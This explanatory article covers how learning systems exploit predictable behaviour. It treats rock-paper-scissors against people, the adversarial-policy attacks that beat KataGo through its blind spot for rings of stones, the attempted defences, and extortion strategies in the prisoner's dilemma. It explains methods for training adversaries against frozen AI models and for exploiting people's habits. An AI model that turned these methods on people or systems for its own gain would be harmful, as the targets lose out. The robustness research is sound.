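# How learning systems exploit predictable behavior in people and other agents

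## Best responses to behavior that does not change

Many computer systems improve at a task through repeated dealings with another party, such as a game opponent, another program, a shopper, or a chatbot user. If the other party keeps behaving the same way while the system improves, the system can learn the regularities in that behavior and exploit them. A poker program can learn that an opponent folds too often, and a subscription website can learn which cancellation page makes people give up on canceling. Game theorists call the ideal end point of this process a best response. They worked out its properties in games, where everyone can see who won and by how much.

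### Policy, reward and best response

The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent observes something, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, and it can involve chance, as in "play rock half the time". The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, and training moves toward it by making the actions that led to more reward more likely. The method works the same way whether the reward stands for games won, clicks or thumbs-up ratings.

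Now put a second party into the environment. Call the system in training the learner and the party it faces the target. If the target follows a fixed policy $\pi_T$, the learner's best response is the policy that earns the most against it:

$$\pi_L^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi_L}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{K} r_L(s_t, a^L_t, a^T_t)\right], \qquad a^L_t \sim \pi_L(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad a^T_t \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

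Here $s_t$ is the situation in round $t$, the two $a$'s are the actions of the learner and the target, $r_L$ is the learner's reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The search is over the learner's policy only, with the target's policy held fixed like the rules of the game.

An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, *Approximate Exploitability*, 2020). A policy's exploitability is its shortfall from that guarantee, which equals how much more a best-responding opponent can win against it than against an equilibrium policy.

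Equilibrium play is safe, but it is not designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues illustrate this in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game. A program close to equilibrium won about 0.72 a game from a weakly trained agent. An opponent trained specifically against that agent won about 2.2 a game, averaged over the two seats, by exploiting habits that the near-equilibrium program did not target.

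### Why a fixed opponent becomes part of the environment

Games are usually difficult for learning systems because the other side learns too. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty as a moving target. Each agent is trying to learn a best response to others who are changing for the same reason, and most of what researchers know about single learners stops applying. Last week's best policy may no longer be the best one because the opponent has changed how it plays.

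Learning to beat an opponent is simpler when the opponent's policy is fixed, because the learner can treat the opponent as part of the environment. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this. In a two-player game, what happens next depends on the current situation and both players' actions. If the opponent draws its actions from a fixed policy, those draws can be included in the rules for how the situation changes, which leaves a single-player problem. The learner can then treat "this opponent plays rock when it is behind" the same way as "this die lands on six one time in six". Standard reinforcement learning applies without modification. The algorithm needs no concept of an opponent and no access to the opponent's inner workings, only the chance to play against it many times.

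The single-player problem can also take far less training to solve than the original game. Gleave and colleagues worked with simulated humanoid robots whose policies had been trained for at least 680 million steps. They trained adversaries against these fixed policies for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time, while the trained adversary stopped it 86% of the time without ever standing up. The adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions, and seeing it disrupted the runner's policy. It had learned to exploit that runner but had learned almost nothing about blocking, since the runner won 99% of the time when the researchers hid the adversary's position from it.

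*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Solly, a program that plays a reduced version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the two-player game, Solly was roughly even with elite human players, winning 48 of 100 hands, but a small neural network trained only against a frozen copy of Solly won 56% of 1,000 hands. Solly did become harder to exploit with practice. In the three-player game, opponents trained to exploit it earned about 1 unit a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones.

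Exploitability alone can be misleading. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also asking how much training an exploiter needs to find the weakness.

### A worked example in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time and averages 0 a round against any opponent. An opponent might play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

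| Learner's move | Against rock (1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time. Mixing in other moves would earn less, since each has a lower average score. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner gains about 250 points by exploiting the habit, while equilibrium play would have earned about zero.

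A learner can find the best response to an opponent who favors rock using a simple procedure that doesn't represent the opponent. It tries each move, keeps a running average of the payoffs and shifts toward the move with the highest average. This is the same problem as choosing among three slot machines with different payout rates. After a hundred tries of each move, the averages are typically within about 0.08 of their true values, which is usually close enough for paper to have the highest average.

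But a learner that always plays paper is itself completely predictable. If the opponent switches to scissors, the learner loses 1 a round, four times what it was gaining. Even if the opponent otherwise keeps the old habit, the learner loses on average once the opponent deliberately plays scissors in more than one round in five. The theory of repeated games addresses how far to exploit a habit given that risk.

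*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured the trade-off between exploiting opponents and being hard to exploit. It used 43 programs, most of them from programming contests in the early 2000s. In matches of 1,000 rounds, the best programs won about 999 against a player who always chooses paper. Random play averaged as many wins as losses against the field. The strongest program, Greenberg, predicted its opponents and averaged 288 more wins than losses per match, and no rival beat it by more than about 4 rounds a match. The trade-off is therefore not strict, because a player that predicts well and hides its own pattern can largely do both.

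Lanctot and colleagues then trained a separate reinforcement learning system against each program. These specialists won an average of 420 a match from their targets, while the most successful rival program against each target averaged 316. Unlike the contest programs, which had to guess which opponent they were facing, each specialist had millions of matches to train against just one.

### How predictable people are

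People are bad at being random on purpose, and several experiments show how much they lose as a result. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2020), Wang, Huang and colleagues paid 52 students to play 300 rounds each against a program made of simple sequence models. In each round, the program used whichever model had done best over the last few rounds. It beat more than 95% of the students.

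Students in the main version of the experiment played a nearly even mix of moves, with a small lean toward rock (about 107 times in 300). *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016) also found this lean. An opponent who always played paper would have finished 9 or 10 rounds ahead. The program finished about 37 ahead, so most of its advantage must have come from patterns in the order of the moves, such as what people tend to do after a win, after a loss, or after two rocks in a row. The model that predicted best also varied a lot from student to student.

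*Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect in a larger group. The program updated itself after every round and beat 298 engaged online players by an average of 15.4 rounds over 300. Results varied about twice as much between players as luck alone would produce, which suggests that some people are much easier to exploit than others. Averaged over a whole game, most of the players' response rates were close to one third. Patterns appeared over short stretches, in which a player would follow a rule such as "change after a loss" and then abruptly drop it. These changes coincided with the player regaining ground, because the program's model of the player had just become outdated.

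The largest of these data sets covers 129,087 choices by 411 people who played against 15 programmed opponents. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) fitted several kinds of behavioral model to it, and all of them predicted people's next moves substantially better than the equilibrium assumption did. Against the two hardest opponents, which tracked sequences in the player's moves, people won less often than they would have by playing at random.

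People also exploit simple patterns in an opponent's behavior but fail to adapt to complicated ones, according to earlier research summarized in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025). Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues had people and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, play matched games against unchanging opponents. The 2025 models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 found the opponents' patterns much sooner than people did.

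Some evidence suggests that people are not always so predictable. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, people who faced opponents with no pattern to exploit played almost randomly as a group, and the habit of repeating a winning move and changing a losing one was no more common than unbiased play. People may also become less predictable when someone exploits their habits. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) reports that when one player responded to the other's recent bias, the other's later moves became more varied, though only nine people took part.

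The margins are also modest. Arai's program gained about 0.05 a round and the students' opponent about 0.12, compared with 0.25 in the worked example. These margins hardly matter in a single game but matter more when a system plays millions of rounds.

### Three kinds of fixed behavior

The opponent in the worked example never changes its behavior. Few real targets are that rigid, but a learner can also exploit less rigid behavior.

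The simplest case is a frozen policy. Developers typically train a model, check it and release it with its internal settings locked. Gleave and colleagues note that this is standard practice in safety-critical systems, because further training after the checks might introduce new faults. But attackers can then practice against an identical target for as long as they like, as they did against a frozen Go program of superhuman strength.

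A target can also change its behavior constantly while following a fixed rule for learning from experience. One of the contest programs in the Lanctot benchmark always plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's last move. A learner that has just played rock can therefore predict paper and answer with scissors. The program then plays rock, the learner answers with paper, and the learner wins every round after the first. The formula for the best response still holds if the "situation" includes whatever the target remembers. The learner's own moves determine what the target does next, so the learner can steer the target as well as predict it. People fit this description only roughly, since Arai's players swapped one rule for another every few rounds.

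The last kind is a habit that is stable across a population. The average can hold even when individuals are erratic, learn, or leave for good. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had people play against randomly assigned partners and observed a persistent cycle in the moves of the group as a whole. A model of how individuals typically respond to the previous round reproduced the cycle. A learner can exploit a population habit even if it never meets the same person twice. People tend to open with rock, so a program that opens with paper against every stranger will win more often than it loses. Of the kinds of fixed behavior, this one matters most for consumer products. A company that tests two versions of a web page on thousands of visitors learns about visitors in general. One visitor who sees through the design hardly affects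 the result, and new visitors keep arriving.

### When adapting to someone becomes exploitation

Systems that adapt to people's predictable behavior often benefit them. Suppose a clinic's booking system learns that a patient tends to miss morning appointments and starts to offer afternoons. The system earns more reward, and the patient is better off. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that language models skilled at reading other people's patterns, the ability they measured, could become better partners or could outmaneuver people in negotiations.

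Exploitation here means gain that depends on a regularity in the target's behavior and leaves the target worse off by its own standard. This definition is easy to apply in a two-player zero-sum game, because every point the learner gains is a point the target loses. In other games, the exploitability number is a poor guide. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game such as driving. A driver who sensibly brakes to avoid a crash can expect pushy drivers to take advantage of it. Dewey and colleagues add that with three or more players, an equilibrium no longer gives the worst-case guarantee that it gives with two. Shops and social networks are even less like zero-sum games, since both sides can gain from the same exchange. Three questions are more useful there than the exploitability number.

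Whether the clinic system's objective matches the patient's interest depends on what its reward counts. If it counts kept appointments, the two match. If it counts income, and the clinic charges for missed appointments, the same learning method can identify eight in the morning as the most profitable time for this patient, even if no programmer intended that outcome.

One can test whether a gain depends on the target's habit by changing the target's behavior and seeing whether the gain survives. "Always paper" earns an average of 0.25 a round against the rock player and nothing against a player who chooses at random, so the whole gain depends on the habit. If a shop sells more because it cut its prices, its gain would easily survive this test.

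One question is whether the target is worse off, by its own standard, than it would have been if the learner had not adapted to the habit. The standard has to be the target's own because losses do not always match harms. A parent who plays rock half the time so that a child can win loses a quarter of a point a round and gets exactly what they wanted. Someone who scrolls through a feed until two in the morning may have enjoyed every item and still wish the next day that they had gone to bed. This is usually the hardest of the questions to settle from data, because a system's logs record what people did but rarely what they wanted.

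## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

Some of the clearest evidence of exploitation comes from games, where it is obvious who lost. A well-studied case is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo. The second program won almost every game against KataGo, even though it was weak enough for beginners to beat.

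### Simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers

Gleave and colleagues first used the method on simulated robots, training several adversaries, including the blocker that won by lying on the ground. In a penalty shootout, an adversary playing goalkeeper also never stood up, and it beat the typical kicker more often than a normal goalkeeper did. In sumo wrestling, a wrestler who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the arena instead. In 88% of games, one opponent fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other opponents, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of its games, and normal wrestlers did better against them.

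The adversary needed particular poses to beat these opponents, not just unfamiliar behavior. A robot that moved at random, or did not move at all, won less than 1% of the time in the blocking and sumo games. The adversary also did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joint positions to vary. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that a target is easier to confuse when the adversary controls more of what the target observes.

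Gleave and colleagues also tried the obvious defense, adversarial training, by training the runner further against the blocker that had beaten it. The blocker's win rate fell to about 10%, but a runner trained only against this adversary lost its ability to get past normal blockers. When the researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. It won by tripping the runner, so the repair had apparently fixed the confusion but left a more ordinary weakness.

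The robots were not very good at their games, and a stronger player might not have had such weaknesses. Go was a demanding test of that idea because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human and learned the game by competing.

### How the adversary learned to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

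KataGo learned by self-play, playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before it moves, KataGo normally searches by following possible continuations and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of positions it examines, called visits, measures how much it searches. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. It surpasses the best humans at around 128 visits a move.

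Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained their adversary by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but the attack did not use the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access, and KataGo is free to download. The adversary learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

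The main change was in the search. A program that trains by self-play uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues had the adversary consult KataGo's network instead. As the search works its way down from a position $x$, it picks the next move $c$ as follows:

$$
c =
\begin{cases}
\arg\max_{c'}\; \bar V(c') + \alpha\, \hat\pi(c' \mid x)\, \dfrac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c')} & \text{if the adversary is to move} \\[2ex]
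\text{a random draw from } \pi_T(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if KataGo is to move}
\end{cases}
$$

On the adversary's turns, $\bar V$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after a move, $\hat\pi$ is the probability that the adversary's network assigns to the move, and $S$ is the number of positions examined. The first term favors moves that have worked well, the second favors moves that the search has rarely examined, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. On KataGo's turns, the search draws a move from KataGo's policy $\pi_T$. A terrible move therefore scores well if KataGo's usual reply to it is worse. This search approximates the best response to a fixed policy.

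The attack treats KataGo as a player that does not search, although KataGo does search in most real games. Wang and colleagues also built a version that simulates KataGo's full search at every step, but this multiplies the computation required by the number of visits KataGo uses. The simpler version worked well enough.

An untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little from losing. KataGo's developers publish snapshots from throughout training, so the adversary started against an early, weak snapshot and moved to a stronger one each time it was winning more than half its games. After the last snapshot, the researchers increased KataGo's search in steps, from 2 visits per move to 131,072.

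The first weakness this process found was almost a technicality of scoring. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere, and KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, the scattered stones kept most of its territory from counting. The adversary won 99.9% of games, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. After the researchers added a hand-written rule against passing early, the adversary lost every game. They repeated the procedure on the patched program and found a second weakness that was much harder to fix.

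The second run took about 2,223 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, use a higher estimate of KataGo's training computing and get 10%. After about half of the run's computing, the adversary was already winning 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

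### The cyclic attack

The adversary first places a small clump of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the clump, and the surrounding stones eventually join into a closed ring. The adversary then slowly builds a wall around the ring, trapping it between the wall and the clump. Finally, the adversary fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring at once. By then it has given away most of the rest of the board, but the capture is large enough to win.

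KataGo has plenty of time to escape. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyze, it estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary started the clump at move 20, began the encirclement at move 74 and needed more than 100 moves to complete it. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most of its losses, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

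Partway through training, the adversary was using a different method to beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It surrounded large groups of any shape and left many of its own stones open to capture. It later came to rely on rings. It began to win consistently against KataGo with search only near the end of training, when it was setting traps that became inescapable several moves before the capture.

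### Results against KataGo, other programs and people

The undefended KataGo lost most of its games at every level of search that Wang and colleagues tried:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used 600 visits a move. At 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing choice at 1,600. But ten million visits take over an hour a move on a good home computer, so more search helps but is not a practical defense. The adversary had also adapted to opponents that search more. When the adversary beat the 10-million-visit version, KataGo's last chance to save the game came about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six in games against a version with little search.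 In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move at a billion.

The adversary also beat programs it had not been trained against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, and the best human players almost never beat these programs.

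People did much better with the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and won even after giving the bot nine free stones. With that handicap, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt. So the weakness is common to many Go programs, and a person who understands the attack can adapt it to a new program more easily than the adversary could.

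The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after a month and more than 2,300 games on the public server, it had a beginner's ranking. The comparison with human players is slightly unfair because its search still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

The adversary's losses to beginners show that its wins over KataGo depend on KataGo's particular mistake. If the adversary had simply become a better Go player than KataGo, its wins would have shown that KataGo's training was inefficient. Instead, beginners beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else, as in rock, paper, scissors. The losses also suggest why, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the professionals and amateurs who had practiced with KataGo since 2019 had exploited either weakness.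 A strong player trying to play well has little reason to spend a hundred moves building a wall around a ring of stones that any competent opponent would rescue.

### Three defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adversarial training, starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he had picked by hand from the adversary's games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the updated program at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against updated networks, and it was winning 47% of games at 4,096 visits when they stopped the run for a conference deadline. They roughly estimated that reaching a 90% win rate would have taken about 10,000 GPU-days, several times what the attack on the undefended KataGo had required.

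Tseng and colleagues retested this defense after KataGo had trained with it for longer, and tested two defenses of their own. They trained new adversaries to attack each defended program. The first two rows of the table show the earlier results of Wang and colleagues. The last column compares the adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the target's.

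| Target | Attack | Target's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing as share of target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
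| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Cyclic, new "atari" adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Cyclic, new "stall" adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. The adversary arranges a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back but can't, because Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had been as good as dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The attack is much less effective when KataGo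 searches more. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training, but the researchers still found a cyclic attack that won most of its games against the May 2024 network.

Hand-picked positions cover only attacks that someone has already seen, so Tseng and colleagues also automated the process. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. After each round, it could usually beat every adversary it had met, given at least 16 visits a move. But the next adversary usually beat it by changing the size or place of the ring, or the shape of the clump inside it. People barely notice these differences and can save the ring just as easily each time.

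Two adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds also beat the final version, but only when it searched lightly. The win rate of one, named "atari", fell from 81% when KataGo used 512 visits to 4% when it used 4,096. So the rounds gave KataGo some protection. They also made it a weaker player, since the original version won 66% of its games against the final one. The approach also takes a lot of computing, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

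The last defense replaced the network's design. The programs known to be vulnerable were almost certainly all convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighboring patches. This may have prevented them from recognizing a large ring as a whole. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. With heavy search, it reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained one won 78% at 65,536 visits.

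The 467% in the table overstates the compute needed for that attack. The transformer had a short training run of 563 GPU-days, and most of the adversary's total compute had gone into beating the original KataGo. Retraining the adversary against the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, which is still most of the compute used to train the transformer. The result therefore shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but not that exploiting it in a fully trained one takes little compute.

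### Where KataGo stands in 2026

In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers resisted the original adversary better than a purely convolutional network of the same depth. The adversary played each network 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. It succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also much better at predicting who would own each point at the end of a game with a ring.

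This is a partial success. The adversary had trained against KataGo, not the mixed network, and simple adversarial training of KataGo had also looked excellent until someone retrained the adversary. The mixed network also still lost nearly a quarter of these games, which is a lot when even a beginner knows how to save the ring.

KataGo now offers transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that they give much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The reported gains are in ordinary play, at which KataGo was already superhuman in 2022 when it lost 97% of its games to the adversary.

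The best evidence on KataGo's robustness is therefore still the May 2024 network, which lost 56% of its games to a retrained adversary at 65,536 visits. The newer networks may be harder to beat, since *ResTNet* found that adding transformer layers helped against the original attack, but they are unlikely to be immune. Between 2022 and 2024, every defended version that researchers attacked with a newly trained adversary had an exploitable weakness, and the attacks usually took a small fraction of the compute used to train the target. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks may provide a full defense, because each individual attack is easy to defend against once it is known.

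### A habit or a gap in training

People who play rock too often still understand the game, and they can drop the habit when they notice that it is losing, as players in the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Arai and colleagues sometimes did mid-game. KataGo's fatal mistake, by contrast, is misjudging whether its ring is safe, and nothing in the game corrects that judgment until it is too late.

Wang and colleagues took positions with a closed ring of stones and changed one or two stones to open the ring, without changing which groups were in danger or what the best next move was. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. A few components in one late layer of the network responded strongly to whether the ring was closed, and training on ring positions changed those components.

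David Wu has suggested that the network misjudges rings because of how it counts the empty points next to a group, which it has to estimate to judge whether the group is safe. The network passes this information from stone to stone, and in a ring the information can travel back to where it started. The network may then count the same points several times and rate the ring as much safer than it is. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain why closing the ring matters so much.

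Self-play may be one reason training never corrected the error. If both sides in a practice game overrate rings, neither has a reason to attack one, and the games contain few examples of a ring being lost. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since convolution alone cannot explain the error. The *ResTNet* experiment suggests that self-play is not the only cause, because its convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human amateurs, with no self-play, and still lost 70% of the time. Rings are rare in human games too, so the simplest explanation for both results is that neither kind of training included enough of them.

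A lack of examples can't fully explain KataGo's losses. After nine rounds of practice, it had trained on a great many rings, and it still lost to ones with a slightly different shape. A person who understands why a surrounded ring dies can apply that understanding to a bigger one without another lesson. The retrained network seems to have learned to recognize particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

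A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the defense experiments, proposes that the newer attacks work by delaying the disaster until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. The adversary set longer traps against heavy search, which supports this idea. But the idea does not explain why the network's evaluation would change when one stone breaks the ring, so distance probably makes the error harder to catch rather than causing it.

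An adversary can exploit either a habit or a gap as long as the target keeps making the same mistake, but what can be done about the mistake depends on which it is. KataGo changes only when its developers train it again, and an attacker can then practice against the new version. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that keep updating the program while its attackers are still learning. Attackers would then have no fixed target to practice on, but developers would lose the usual safeguard of checking a system once and then leaving it unchanged.

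## Repeated games and bargaining against an opponent that does not adapt

Go is a zero-sum game, so KataGo's adversary could win only what KataGo lost. In most dealings between people, companies or software agents, both sides can gain, and each depends partly on the other's willingness to cooperate. An opponent can still exploit a fixed policy in these games, as the adversary exploited KataGo's. But a player can also use a fixed policy to put pressure on an opponent that adapts.

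### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. In a single game, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Over many rounds, players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves, which makes cooperation possible. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

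Game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split on the other player. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. In the long run, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of the target's gain, whatever the target does. If this multiple, the extortion factor, is 3, the average scores of the extortioner ($s_E$) and the target ($s_T$) satisfy

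$$s_E - 1 = 3\,(s_T - 1)$$

The extortioner only has to remember the previous round:

| Previous round | Extortioner's payoff | Target's payoff | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only the target cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

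The last column shows the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its current move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Each entry equals $[(r_E - 1) - 3(r_T - 1)]/26$, where $r_E$ and $r_T$ are the extortioner's and target's payoffs in that round. After mutual cooperation, for example, it is (2 − 6)/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The numerator must therefore average zero too, which gives the equation above. This argument holds however the target plays. Press and Dyson prove the result using determinants, and also show that a longer memory would not help the target.

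The long-run averages against three simple targets are:

| Target's behavior | Target's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 21/11 (1.91) | 41/11 (3.73) |

A target that wants the highest score should therefore always cooperate, even though the extortioner then cooperates in only 7 of every 11 rounds. The target scores more this way than it would by defecting, but much less than the 3 points a round it would get against tit-for-tat.

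The extortioner never adapts, and it profits because the target adapts by a fixed rule. Press and Dyson simulated targets that kept making small changes to raise their own scores against an extortion factor of 5. Every target ended up with the score it would get by always cooperating, which was 1.59 against the extortioner's 3.94, although they did not prove that this must always happen.

An extortioner that demands too much leaves its target almost no reason to cooperate, because the target's best score falls toward 1 as the extortion factor rises. A target who realizes that the extortioner might back down can also refuse to cooperate and hold out for better terms, though this lowers both players' scores. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner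 has set its strategy and will no longer change it.

Extortioners also do badly against each other, since two of them end up defecting forever. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) showed that extortioners' strategies are not stable in evolving populations unless extortioners can recognize one another. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that a related family of generous strategies, which forgive defection, dominates in all but the smallest populations.

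### How people responded to extortion

The theory predicts that a person who wants to earn as much as possible will give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this on 60 students from a first-year biology course. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, and each point was worth 10 euro cents. The researchers didn't tell the students how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. Two of the programs were extortionate, and the stronger one used a factor of 3. The other two were generous. They opened by cooperating, forgave some defections and let the other player finish ahead. Against all four, the students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

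The extortionate programs beat their human opponents, as they were mathematically guaranteed to do. The stronger one earned 19.2 cents a round, and the people facing it earned about 13. It would have earned about 37 cents if those people had always cooperated. The two generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7 cents, more than either extortionate one, because people cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds and with the extortioners in only 34.2%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with 1 in 30 of those facing a generous program.

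Each drop of ten percentage points in a person's cooperation rate cost the strong extortioner about 2.9 cents a round and the person about 1.1 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusal to cooperate as costly punishment, motivated at least partly by fairness, and more than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. They doubt another explanation, that 60 rounds were too few to learn that cooperating pays, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

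A simpler habit, copying the other side's last move, could also explain much of the result. People cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. The extortionate programs opened by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a person who mostly copied their last move would get stuck in mutual defection without intending to punish anyone. Whether people were punishing or copying, their behavior limited how much the extortionate programs could gain.

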